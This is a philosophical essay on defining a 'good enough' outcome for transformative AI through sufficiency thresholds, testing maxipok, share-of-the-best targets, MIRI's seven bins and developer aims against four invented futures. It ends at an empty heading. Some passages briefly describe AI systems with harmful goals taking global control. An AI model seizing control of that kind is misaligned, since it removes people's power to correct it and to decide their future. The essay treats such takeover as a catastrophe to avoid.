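# Defining a minimally acceptable outcome for transformative AI using sufficiency thresholds

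## Why a plan for AI needs a definition of "good enough"

A minimally acceptable outcome for transformative AI is the least good future that people who plan for AI would still count as a success. One way to define it is with a sufficiency threshold, the level of welfare at which a person has enough. By this standard, an outcome is acceptable if the people in it have decent lives, even if a much better one was achievable. The approach borrows from sufficientarianism, a family of views in moral philosophy that say it matters especially, or solely, that people have enough. An alternative is to aim for the best achievable future.

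The two aims often call for the same actions, since most things that would ruin a decent future would also ruin an excellent one. They conflict when a government or company has to choose between a likely decent future and a less likely but far better one. For example, a cautious plan for developing AI might have a 95% chance of giving everyone a decent life and almost no chance of anything better, while a bold plan might have a 30% chance of a future many times better and a 70% chance of ruin. A planner who wants everyone to have enough would choose the cautious plan, but one who wants the best future may well choose the bold plan, depending on how much better its good outcome is.

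*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay on what people concerned with the long-term future should prioritise, describes a less extreme hypothetical case of the same kind, in which small terrorist groups have gained bioweapons that could kill everyone on Earth. If governments form a strong world government, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But there is also less cultural and moral diversity and more authoritarian control, which lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If extinction is worth nothing, the future is worth on average 99% of its full value without the world government and 95% with it. Forming the world government is therefore worse on average, even though it is the only choice that rules out extinction from bioterrorism.

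In AI strategy, the conflict is clearest in decisions about speed. *Viatopia* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a choice between accelerating AI to cure disease and reach abundance sooner, and slowing down to invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects great benefits for medicine, science and poverty reduction alongside serious risks, and thinks a pause in development is neither feasible nor desirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to allow time to negotiate an international slowdown. Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as how long it will take to learn to build very capable AI safely.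 But two people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about how much benefit to give up for a given gain in safety. To decide that, they need some view of what counts as good enough.

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) introduced this definition and gave more concrete tests. For example, AI would qualify if it could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of employing people. A system that only sped up science could also qualify, even if it weren't conscious and didn't match humans at everything.

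A change of that size might be hard to reverse. Lock-in happens when values, institutions or distributions of power become fixed for a very long time. *Beyond Existential Risk* names several decisions that could lock in once AI is advanced enough: whether humans hand control to AI, whether a permanent world government forms, what legal rights digital beings have, and who gets the resources of space. These decisions may come soon. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives a greater than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid self-reinforcing growth in AI capability, starts within ten years. The claim about permanence is less well supported. Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, lists lock-in among the weakest points of his own case for the importance of this century and calls his main discussion of it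 "pretty hand-wavy". If lock-in is a real possibility, though, both kinds of mistake become more serious, because a reckless plan could make a disaster permanent and a plan that aims only for a decent future could permanently rule out a better one.

### Welfare, thresholds and gambles

Philosophers and economists usually start with individual lives when they compare a decent future with a better one. A welfare level is a number for how well a whole life goes for the one who lives it. *The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) follows the standard convention of setting the neutral level at 0, meaning that a life at 0 is exactly as good for its subject as a life without any experiences. A life spent entirely in dreamless unconsciousness would be at 0, and a life at −10 would be worse than that.

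The sufficiency threshold, written θ, is the welfare level at which a person has enough. In the examples below, θ is 20, so a person at 25 has enough and a person at 12 doesn't, even though life at 12 is better than neutral for that person.

A critical level, written α, is the level of welfare at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse, if everyone else's welfare stays the same. If α is 10, adding someone at 15 improves the outcome and adding someone at 5 makes it worse, even though a life at 5 is good for the person living it. α need not equal θ or the neutral level.

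Total utilitarianism is the view that one outcome is better than another if the sum of everyone's welfare is greater. For a population of *n* people with welfare levels *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, the value of the outcome is

V = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ.

An outcome in which three people have welfare levels of 30, 20 and −5 is worth 45. The critical level here is 0, so any life above neutral adds value.

Plans have uncertain results, which are usually evaluated by their expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of an outcome worth 100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 50. Comparisons between gambles can also be used to define amounts of value in the first place. *No Easy Eutopia*, a chapter by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in the collection *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), defines an excellent future as more than twice as good as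 a decent one if and only if a coin toss between the excellent future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the decent future. So anyone who judges the guarantee at least as good as the coin toss must hold that the excellent future is at most twice as good, however many people live in it. Adding up welfare is one contested way to set these amounts, and other moral views give different ones.

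### Four example futures

The table shows four futures. Each entry counts only the lives that the future adds to those already lived, so Extinction adds none. The numbers are invented to illustrate how different rules work.

| Future | Lives it adds | Total welfare (billions of units) | People below θ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 10 billion people at 50 | 500 | none |
| Crowded | 1,000 billion people at 12 | 12,000 | all 1,000 billion |
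| Vast | 1,000 billion people at 80 and 1 billion at 5 | 80,005 | 1 billion |
| Extinction | nobody | 0 | none |

A total utilitarian ranks them, from best to worst, Vast, Crowded, Modest, Extinction. Crowded has 24 times the total wellbeing of Modest, although nobody in Crowded has enough and everybody in Modest has far more than enough. Someone who cared only about minimizing the number of people below the threshold would rank Modest and Extinction joint first, because neither has anyone below it, and Vast behind both. This kind of tie is an old worry about threshold views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, a sufficientarian account based only on the rights of future people may give no reason to prefer a future of people living far above the threshold to a future with no people at all. A usable floor therefore also needs a rule about whether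 there should be people.

With the same totals, maximising expected value can depart far from ordinary caution. Suppose planners must choose between Modest for certain and a gamble with a 1% chance of Vast and a 99% chance of Extinction. The gamble has an expected total of about 800, compared with 500 for Modest, so a total utilitarian who maximises expected value would gamble. They would prefer the gamble until the chance of Vast fell to about 1 in 160.

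### Why aim at a floor, and why not

One reason to want a floor is that it may be safer to pursue than the best future. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that only a narrow range of possible futures achieves even half the value of the best feasible ones. A civilisation could miss that range by staying in one solar system when it could have settled a galaxy, having a population of the wrong size, or pursuing happiness when achievement and knowledge also matter. Its members could still have decent lives. More futures meet the floor, so reaching it requires less control over events and perhaps fewer dangerous risks. But a society that owned vast numbers of digital beings and let them suffer would miss the best future and, if those beings count morally, the floor too. The example of the world government above also shows that measures to keep people safe can do lasting damage.

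Another reason to define "good enough" is that people may find it easier to agree on than an ideal. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even the present world is a catastrophe by the standards of many moral outlooks, though for different reasons. For most religious views, the reason is that most people follow the wrong faith or none. For environmentalism, it is climate change and the loss of species, and for various forms of socialism, it is inequality and the alienation of workers. People who disagree this much won't settle on one ideal, but they might still agree on what the philosopher John Rawls called primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. Forethought extends the idea to whole societies, with a provisional list that includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low levels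 of catastrophic risk. This is promising, but people who agree that abundance is useful may still disagree about how much is enough, or whose lives have to reach that level. An opponent of abortion might deny that a rich and peaceful society which permits it is even minimally acceptable.

Another reason to define "good enough" is that nobody knows what the ideal future is. Many of the utopias in philosophy and fiction, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, look dystopian to later readers, and Forethought's essay gives no reason to expect that a utopia designed today would fare better. MacAskill thinks people should act as though they had almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like. He proposes reaching a condition from which society can find its own way to something near the best, rather than settling for a minimum. Not knowing the ideal is a good reason not to try to build it now,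 but a much weaker reason to stop looking for it.

The main argument against a floor is that it may give up nearly everything people could achieve. In the table, planners who settle for Modest when they could have had Vast lose more than 99% of the available welfare. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* cautions that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value need not be barren or hollow. Everyone in Modest has a life at 50, well above the threshold. The loss consists of good lives that are never lived and the extra welfare that people in Vast would have had. How much this loss matters depends on one's view of population ethics.

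### Three roles for a floor

How much a floor gives up also depends on how planners use it. If they treat it as a stopping point, they have no duty to improve things beyond it. Rawls's account of what each generation owes the next is roughly of this kind. According to the *Intergenerational Justice* entry, it requires people to save for their successors until just institutions are secure, but not to save more after that. They must still maintain those institutions, and Rawls thought they should also leave their descendants at least the equivalent of what they had received. Planners who treated the floor this way could reach Modest, protect it and never pursue Vast, so the charge of wasted potential applies fully to them.

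Planners can instead treat the floor as a constraint while pursuing something better. They may try for Vast, but only by routes that don't put decent lives at serious risk. They would therefore reject the gamble with a 99% chance of extinction, however high its expected value. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave room for this position. They argue that if great futures are as hard to reach as they believe, people should hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction over the guarantee of many futures that seem wonderful. But they add in a footnote that hoping for a gamble is different from being entitled to choose it, because taking large risks on others' behalf may be very wrong. Planners also need to state how much risk the constraint allows, because allowing none would rule out almost any AI policy, including a pause.

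Planners can also treat a floor as their first priority, working to secure it before putting their remaining effort into improving the future beyond it. Nick Bostrom puts a very low floor first when he advises maximising the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a practical reason for this order, which is that if people get the most important challenges of advanced AI right, they can correct other mistakes over time.

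The moral case depends on how strong the priority is. Under absolute priority, any gain below the threshold outranks every gain above it. In Vast, lifting one person from 5 to 6 would matter more than lifting all 1,000 billion of the best-off from 80 to 90. Weaker versions give extra weight to gains for people below the threshold, but large enough benefits to others can outweigh them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the weaker kind as more plausible between generations. In a population as large as Vast's, someone will almost always fall below the threshold, so planners who follow absolute priority would almost never move on to helping anyone else, while weaker priority would let them.

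## Targets already proposed for AI, and where each sets its bar

Some writers on AI define an acceptable outcome as achieving a share of the best possible future, some by the lives people should have, and others by the disasters to avoid. The same future can meet one of these definitions and fail another, even when everyone agrees on the facts about it.

### Avoiding existential catastrophe

Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome". *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the definition of an OK outcome as "any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe". Existential catastrophe includes both extinction and the permanent, drastic loss of potential.

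Survival alone doesn't make an outcome OK. If a totalitarian regime took over the world and never ended, people would survive but most of what they could have achieved would be lost. The same would be true if an AI with harmful goals took control and kept some humans alive, as humans conserve giant pandas.

In other ways the bar is low. It protects humanity's potential but doesn't require anyone to have a good life. It also doesn't specify how large a loss counts as drastic. In the earlier bioweapons example, the world government permanently reduces civilisation's value by 5% and the outcome still counts as OK, but it's unclear whether a permanent loss of 40% would.

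Among the four example futures, Extinction fails and Vast passes. Welfare numbers aren't enough to determine whether the other two pass. If the 1,000 billion people in Crowded could have reformed their society at any time but never did, they kept their potential and Crowded is an OK outcome. If a regime had permanently stopped them from improving their lives, Crowded could be an existential catastrophe. Under a simpler bar that required only survival, Crowded would pass in both cases, although nobody in it has enough.

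Bostrom first made the argument for total utilitarians who are neutral about risk, writing that for them reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He later offered maxipok to anyone acting out of impersonal concern for others, but said it was at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion". A single wrong answer, as in the world government case, therefore doesn't refute it. A fairer test is whether people who follow it do better than people who follow some other simple rule.

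Bostrom has also said that the idea of existential risk is most useful when nearly all the likely futures are either very good or very bad. It is less useful if many futures are about equally likely and their value varies continuously. The example futures are closer to the second case. A planner who called Modest, Crowded and Vast all OK would ignore enormous differences in total welfare.

He replies that many sufficiently good civilisations might move towards the best course over time, so few would stay in the middle. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers with an immortal dictator who controls the world. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might choose never to find out, to avoid a change of heart. That seems right, and the problem doesn't require a single ruler. People in any society can know what would be better and prefer something else. Unless survivors very probably converge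 on something near the best, "OK" covers futures that differ enormously in value.

### A share of the best possible future

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist known for warning that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, gives a more demanding definition in *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. Traders assume that artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human's, has turned out okay, and bet on the reason. Yudkowsky defines an okay outcome as one that achieves "at least 20% of the maximum attainable cosmopolitan value" and in which "existing humans don't suffer death or any other awful fates".

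"Cosmopolitan" here means that the good of minds very unlike human ones also counts. The maximum is the value people could have reached with an AI that correctly carried out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

If Vast is the best attainable future, Modest achieves 0.6% of the maximum total utilitarian value and Crowded achieves 15%, so both fail. Vast meets the first condition, but the table can't show whether it meets the second because it leaves out people already alive. If the AI that produced Vast had first killed everyone on Earth, the outcome wouldn't be okay. Yudkowsky allows one exception, for a case where the present civilisation collapses before powerful AI arrives and a wiser one succeeds it. The outcome can then be okay even if many people now alive die.

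Readers of the question objected that 20% was arbitrary, and one asked why 20% should be okay but 0.00002% should not. A civilisation with only 0.00002% of the reachable universe could still flourish across hundreds of galaxies, and most people would find it strange to call that a failure. Doing so could also mislead the public, because someone who hears that AI will probably end badly is unlikely to realise that "badly" includes this outcome.

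A defender of the high bar replied that people have no feeling for numbers this large, so both shares seem infinite to someone today. But if you learned that your life could have been a million times better, and that somebody had decided for you that the difference wasn't worth bothering about, you would probably mind.

Yudkowsky called the figure "arbitrary and personal". Given how bad the prospects looked, he would grab a future above about 20%, but much below that he would keep looking. This is a form of satisficing, choosing an option that is good enough rather than the best one. It is a sensible way to decide when to stop searching, but it makes the bar depend on the alternatives. If the prospects improved, the same person might reasonably hold out for 40% and reject a future they had previously considered okay.

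*No Easy Eutopia*, the Forethought chapter by MacAskill and Moorhouse discussed above, calls a future "mostly great" if it has at least 50% of the value of a best feasible future, and "near-best", or a eutopia, if it has at least 90%. Forethought uses these thresholds as labels for research and doesn't propose either as the least that people should accept. There is "nothing magical" about the 50% line, since moving from 10% to 20% is worth as much as moving from 45% to 55%.

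The measure of the best also differs from Yudkowsky's. A best feasible future is one "at the 99.99th percentile of our distribution of how well things could go", so there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing better. This keeps physically possible but extremely unlikely futures from setting the standard, but it makes the standard depend on people's forecasts. Suppose forecasters gave Vast a chance of 1 in 100,000 and Crowded a chance of 1 in 10. The 99.99th percentile would then fall on Crowded, and a total utilitarian would have to call Crowded near-best, although nobody in it has enough. If the forecasters later raised the chance of Vast to 1 in 1,000, Crowded would drop to 15% of the best without any change in anyone's life.

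A share of the best also means little until people agree how to measure value. A total utilitarian who takes Vast as the best puts Modest far below all three percentages. Someone who judged futures by average welfare would put Modest at about 63% of Vast and call it mostly great. Modest's share also varies between people if they measure value by the gambles they would accept, as Forethought does. Under that approach, a future worth 20% of the best is as good as a 20% chance of the best and an 80% chance of near-term extinction. Anyone who would rather have Modest for certain than take that gamble on Vast must rate Modest above 20%. Many people would probably turn the gamble down, so they should consider Modest valuable enough to be okay in Yudkowsky's sense, whatever the total welfare in each future.

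### Seven bins from utopia to dystopia

In 2022 Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted futures into seven bins to express how likely different outcomes were depending, for example, on whether people solve the problem of aiming superintelligent AI at what they want. The bins cover the whole range of value, so they show where a floor could go. Several benchmarks refer to the reachable universe, the part that a civilisation starting from Earth could settle before it met the limits of physics or the borders of advanced aliens.

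The table's last column places the four example futures, assuming that total welfare measures value and that Vast is the best achievable future.

| Bin | Benchmark | Example future |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | Vast |
| Weak Utopia | Loses more than 5%, but at least as good as a reachable universe full of "glorious merely-human civilizations" | |
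| Pretty Good | At least as good as a reachable universe full of lives like that of "a typical fairly-happy circa-2022 human" | |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | Modest, Crowded |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | Extinction |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | |
| Strong Dystopia | "About as bad as physically possible" | |

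Modest does badly because the Pretty Good benchmark combines the quality of lives with their number. Suppose the reachable universe has room for the 1,001 billion people in Vast. The total in Modest would match the benchmark only if a fairly happy life in 2022 were worth less than 0.5, barely better than no experience at all. Crowded would match it if such a life were worth just under 12. Crowded therefore comes much closer to Pretty Good than Modest does, but both end up in the same bin.

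The Pretty Good benchmark would be a more natural floor without the requirement to fill the universe. It would then require only that everyone live at least as well as a fairly happy person did in 2022, which Modest might well satisfy. But Soares had a reason to include scale. He thinks that humans without superintelligent AI would produce far worse outcomes than humans with an AI that shared their aims, and that giving up on superintelligence permanently would be a terrible mistake. A standard for individual lives alone might make giving it up look acceptable.

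### A future in which everyone is happy

Forethought also describes a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, "all wonderfully happy". They choose whether to live on Earth or beyond it, and may do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There are many cultures and groups to join. Science and technology advance without endangering the world. People settle conflicts by bargaining instead of war, and they have stopped and reversed the destruction of nature. Animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

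Forethought uses this description to test a view it calls easygoing liberalism, which holds that material abundance and individual freedom are more or less enough for a mostly great future. Common-sense utopia qualifies on this view. Forethought doubts the view because it thinks even such a future could contain a serious moral flaw that its inhabitants don't notice.

*Beyond Existential Risk* uses a gamble to illustrate the strong intuition that common-sense utopia must be close to the best future. The gamble has a 99.9% chance of painless extinction in the near term and a 0.1% chance of some even better future. According to common sense, no future is good enough to make that gamble better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. If value is measured by gambles, this shows only that common-sense utopia has more than a thousandth of the value of the best future. Calling it mostly great requires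 the much stronger claim that the guarantee is at least as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction, though plenty of people would accept that claim.

Unlike the percentages, the description doesn't require anyone to know what the best future is, but it would be too demanding as a floor. Vast fails because 1 person in 1,001 has a life at 5, so not everyone is wonderfully happy. Modest might meet the standard for individual lives, if a life at 50 counts as wonderfully happy, but its 10 billion people are too few to match the rest of the description. A more usable version would require decent lives instead of wonderful ones and leave out the size of the population, which is roughly what a sufficiency threshold does.

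### Ruling out the worst

Other proposals set the bar at avoiding catastrophe, without describing a good future. In 2022, David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, suggested that people first "specify the absence of a catastrophe", perhaps with a few limited constructive tasks such as supplying clean water, and build AI that reliably meets that specification. They could then take on the harder task of specifying human values later, with more time and less danger.

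The plan depends on what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. Suppose an AI has a model of the world that predicts possible courses of events. A safety feature gives each course of events τ a score

*f*(τ) ≤ 0,

where 0 means that nothing has gone wrong in the respect that the feature measures. The hypothesis is that there is some set of features, simple enough for humans to understand, with two properties. If every score is close to 0, humanity is very probably safe from existential catastrophe. And it is feasible, with technology within scientific reach, to keep every score at 0 with high probability.

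Dalrymple compares this to protecting someone's hearing, which only requires keeping the sound below 80 decibels, not understanding music. Similarly, an AI might keep people safe without knowing what makes their lives go well.

He hopes to build the features from boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and its surroundings, which the AI must not let anything violate. Such rules could protect people from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer, because it develops inside the body and an AI might have to cross the body's boundary to treat it. So the proposal leaves much ordinary suffering in place.

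That would be a serious fault in a definition of a good future, but Dalrymple's target is for a dangerous period. He is optimistic about finding rules that would keep people safe for a few weeks while they look for a better solution, but relying on those rules for decades could be risky. Extinction fails this test if it happens while the rules are meant to apply. The other three futures could pass, including Crowded, because a person's boundary can stay intact even if they have very little.

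Researchers who give special weight to preventing suffering start from the opposite end of the scale to Yudkowsky. Lukas Gloor, for example, has argued for "fail-safe" measures, which would make AI less likely to create vast amounts of suffering even if people fail to control it. The aim is to stay out of the bottom two of the seven bins. One argument for doing this first is that avoiding the very worst outcomes may be easier than getting everything right. Another is that nearly every moral view treats extreme suffering on a huge scale as a disaster, so people with very different ideals could cooperate to prevent it.

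All four example futures, including Extinction, meet this bar because nobody in any of them has a life below the neutral level. Anyone who used the bar as a complete definition of success would therefore have to consider extinction acceptable, though a person can sensibly work on preventing the worst outcomes first without believing that.

### What AI developers say they are aiming for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave and what the company means by a safe transition to transformative AI. It says that humanity doesn't need to get everything right, but does need to "avoid irrecoverable mistakes". Among the worst of these, it lists a global takeover, either by AIs whose goals conflict with humanity's or by a group of people who use AI to seize power illegitimately, and it says explicitly that this group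 could be Anthropic.

They would also be fairly happy with a world that had highly advanced technology but kept "a level of diversity and balance of power roughly comparable to today's", and reasonably optimistic that it would eventually lead to a good future. They would rather start there than follow a more centralised path, even one based on values that sound appealing now, because they think nobody is sure what is beneficial in the long run and want the process to be fair, inclusive and legitimate.

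This is a standard for institutions, and it doesn't directly measure how well anyone lives. Today's balance of power exists alongside severe poverty and, as Forethought notes, farming that gives tens of billions of animals a year lives of misery. A world could keep that balance without changing either. Askell and colleagues can reasonably reply that they are describing a good position from which to correct mistakes, and that people would go on to improve things, but this relies on people using the opportunity. In Crowded, 1,000 billion people would still not have enough even if power were widely shared and every mistake correctable.

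OpenAI gives control similar importance. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and that people must keep control of the future. They use this aim to argue both for continuing to build AI and for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Maximizing empowerment has no stopping point, since people could always have more power to shape their lives. Requiring human control excludes any future in which people have lost it, even if they live well. This could rule out Vast, since OpenAI would presumably count a future as a failure if AI systems had taken charge, however generously they looked after everyone.

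OpenAI's mission comes closer to a standard for each person. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, also from 2026, describes the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". One of the company's goals is to deliver the benefits of scientific progress and economic growth. But a person can benefit and still not have enough. Someone whose welfare rises from 5 to 12 has benefited a great deal but is still below the threshold of 20. It is also unclear how the mission applies to people who wouldn't otherwise have existed, since they have no earlier or alternative level of welfare to compare with.

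### How the bars treat the four futures

The next table compares the main targets, again using total welfare and treating Vast as the best feasible future. "Depends" means the welfare numbers aren't enough for a verdict. The last row adds a simple sufficiency threshold.

| Target | Type | Modest | Crowded | Vast | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK outcome (maxipok) | Exclusion | Depends | Depends | Passes | Fails |
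| Okay outcome (20%) | Share of the best, plus an exclusion | Fails | Fails | Passes, if people now alive fare well | Fails |
| Mostly great (50%) or near-best (90%) | Share of the best | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Balance of power and correctable mistakes | Exclusion | Depends | Depends | Depends | Fails |
| No vast suffering | Exclusion | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone at 20 or above | Standard per person | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes, as nobody is below |

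Modest, where everyone lives well, and Crowded, where nobody has enough, both fail the share-of-the-best bars because they fall too far below Vast. Both can pass the exclusions, and only the standard per person distinguishes between them by how people live.

This simple form still has the fault of accepting Extinction, and it also rejects Vast because about one person in a thousand falls below the threshold. Yudkowsky's definition suggests a fix for the first fault, since it joins two conditions of different types. A floor could likewise require both that people have enough and that humanity avoids existential catastrophe. The second fault is harder to fix, because allowing some people to fall below the threshold means deciding how many may do so and how far.

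## Deciding whose lives count and what a decent life requires

The four example futures are based on the assumptions that welfare is a single number and that a person has enough at 20. Someone defining a real threshold has to choose what to measure, how much is enough, and which beings the threshold covers before anyone can tell who falls short.

### What to measure

A threshold can apply to at least four things. Resources are what a person has, such as income or housing. Needs are what a person must have to survive or avoid serious harm. Capabilities are what a person can do and be, such as travelling safely or taking part in politics. Welfare is the measure used in the example futures, though philosophers disagree about whether it consists of happiness, life satisfaction or something else.

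These measures mostly give the same result for someone who is starving, but they can give very different results for life after AI replaces human work. Suppose a former accountant lives in a country where AI does nearly every job. The state pays her $50 a day, well above the British poverty line, and she has a comfortable flat and good medical care. But the government no longer depends on its citizens' work or taxes and has stopped holding elections, and she can't find anything to do that seems to matter. In a survey, she rates her satisfaction with her life as 4 on a scale from 0 to 10.

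She has enough by a resource standard, but whether her needs are met depends on which needs count. She has everything she needs to survive. Len Doyal and Ian Gough's account, which Schuppert's *Satisfying Future People's Basic Needs* calls ground-breaking, also counts autonomy as a need, and she has lost much of hers. She fails a capability standard that includes political participation. Her welfare looks low if it consists of satisfaction with life, but might be fine if it consists of happiness and her days are pleasant. Suppose she gets used to her situation and five years later rates her satisfaction with life at 8. That rating is high, although she has no more power than before.

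Her country would pass a floor that measured only income. That is a serious gap in a standard for AI, because people can lose control of their society while remaining well fed. However, governments can observe and deliver income much more easily than purpose. One compromise is to require enough of several things separately. *What Do 'Humans' Need?* (Davies, 2023) describes a version in which the aspects of sufficiency aren't fully interchangeable, so a larger income wouldn't make up for the accountant's lost vote. This seems better suited to AI than a single measure, though every added item gives people more to disagree about. The single welfare numbers in the example futures hide those disagreements, because anyone who assigned them would already have decided how much income a vote is worth.

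### Grounds for a threshold

Basic needs are a popular basis for a sufficiency threshold. *Basic Needs and Sufficiency*, for instance, argues that each generation ought to enable later ones to meet needs such as drinkable water, food and health care. Needs seem more urgent than wants. In Schuppert's example, an exhausted child in a desert asks for water, and anyone with plenty to spare should obviously give some. A child in a garden who says "I need water" to fill a water pistol has a much weaker claim because of what the water is for.

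The list of needs depends on the end they serve. If the end is survival, the list is short and every item is urgent, but an endless supply of nutritious porridge would meet the need for food. A decent life also requires such things as education, social ties and some freedom. A flourishing life might require a smartphone or a fulfilling love life, but few people think that others have an urgent duty to supply those. Schuppert defends the decent-life standard and accepts that it is vaguer. Education, for example, has to mean something that people needed in 13th-century Greenland and also need in France today. Planners would then have to work out what counts as education in each society, including one where AI does most of the work.

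Human rights are another possible ground, and they have more political standing because governments have already endorsed them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, includes a right to a standard of living adequate for health and well-being, but it doesn't specify what level is adequate. It also includes a right to work, which would be hard to interpret if AI did almost every job better and more cheaply than people.

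Other philosophers start from a person's own attitude to their life. Chung (2016) explains in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?* that, for Frankfurt, people have enough when they are reasonably content with what they have, regardless of what anyone else has. A contented person may recognise that more would be better, but has no active interest in getting it. Robert Huseby adds that the person must be content for good reason. Someone who is content only because others have manipulated them doesn't have enough.

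Davies has another reason for counting people's own evaluations. If having enough requires the ability to plan one's own life, some people with severe cognitive disabilities could never count as having enough. Yet their carers often report that they live well, for example because they are happy or have loving relationships. Defining contentment as a judgment about one's life as a whole can exclude them too, so Davies also counts contentment as a feeling, the relaxed and pleasant state of having no immediate worries.

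He proposes a second, lower line at the point where people find their situation tolerable. He counts a situation as intolerable if it crushes them, for instance by grinding them down emotionally or making them wonder whether life is worth it. Carrying on isn't enough to make a situation tolerable, since people carry on through terrible suffering. Behaviour can be evidence that a situation is intolerable. Someone who gives up an activity they loved because of pain, or who accepts constant drowsiness from strong painkillers, probably finds the pain very hard to bear.

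One worry is that people's evaluations depend on what they are used to. A rich person might find life intolerable without heating at 30°C, while a very poor person might be content with little. Davies replies that the rich person has a weaker claim if they could change their tastes fairly easily, and that contentment is only one of the things that matter. This also seems right for the accountant. Her 8 suggests that her life feels good to her, but she still has a complaint about the elections.

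### Why here and not slightly higher?

Whatever the justification for a threshold, its exact position can be questioned. If the threshold is 20, a person at 19.9 and a person at 20.1 have almost identical lives, but only the second has enough. The problem is much larger in the example futures. In Crowded, all 1,000 billion people have enough if θ is 12, but none do if it is 12.1.

The most common reply is to put the line where a small change makes a big moral difference. Having just enough food to survive is very different from having slightly too little, and being just able to run one's own life is very different from being just unable to. This approach works best for survival, but a floor that required only survival would be far too low. The approach is harder to defend at higher levels because, as Davies points out, supposedly universal goods such as autonomy aren't part of every good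 life.

Another reply is to use several thresholds for different purposes. Davies doubts that one threshold can mark both the point below which a person's claims are urgent and the point above which they fade. He uses tolerability for the first and contentment for the second, so not every discontented person has urgent claims. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* argues that people who support a minimum threshold also have very good reasons to adopt an upper limit that nobody should exceed. Each threshold is easier to justify when it serves fewer purposes, but a critic can still ask why it isn't slightly higher.

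Planners can also accept that the line is vague. They might say that people below 15 clearly lack enough, people above 25 clearly have it, and the cases in between are uncertain. Crowded, with everyone at 12, still fails, and Modest, with everyone at 50, still passes. The edges of the band are arbitrary too, but that matters much less if moving them by a few points doesn't change the verdict. This seems the most useful reply for planning. Planners can tell Modest from Crowded without knowing the exact threshold, though they would need to know it fairly well to judge a future in which most people were at 19.

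A more formal reply is to derive the line instead of assuming it. *Haves and Have-Nots* (Chambers and Ye, 2023) starts with a fixed group of people and a ranking of the ways to distribute goods among them. It assumes that the ranking is complete and consistent, that it doesn't matter which person gets which share, and that people whose shares stay the same don't affect the comparison (separability).

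Sufficientarian judgment is a new condition that applies when everyone has the same share and then Alice's share changes in a way that makes society worse off. Under this condition, only a further change to Alice's share can then make society any better off, and no change to Bob's can.

Together these conditions allow at most two grades of share. Suppose there were three, called good, middling and poor, and that society was better off whenever one person moved up a grade. Start with everyone at middling and move Alice down to poor. Sufficientarian judgment implies that nothing that happens to Bob can now improve things. But separability implies that moving Bob from middling to good is an improvement whatever Alice has. These two conclusions contradict each other, so there can't be three grades.

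If there are two grades, call the shares in the higher one the sufficient set, *S*. Chambers and Ye prove that a ranking meets all their conditions if and only if it counts the people whose shares are in *S*. Distribution *x* is at least as good as distribution *y* exactly when

|{*i* : *x*ᵢ ∈ *S*}| ≥ |{*i* : *y*ᵢ ∈ *S*}|,

where *x*ᵢ is what person *i* gets under *x*, and the bars mean the number of people in the set.

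None of the conditions includes a threshold, so this shows how a line between enough and not enough can follow from more general principles. But it doesn't settle where the line goes, because the conditions hold just as well if *S* begins at 12, 20 or 50. To find where it begins, you would need to know which changes to one person's life make society better, which is what people were arguing about. Sufficientarian judgment is also very demanding. If everyone is at 20, *S* begins at 20 and Alice slips to 19, then even a huge benefit to Bob can't make up for her loss.

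The same approach works for several goods at once. If more of one good can never make up for a loss of another, the sufficient set usually consists of every share with at least a fixed amount of each good. This matches the view that a higher income can't compensate the accountant for losing her vote, but only because it assumes the two can't substitute for each other.

### The lines people already measure

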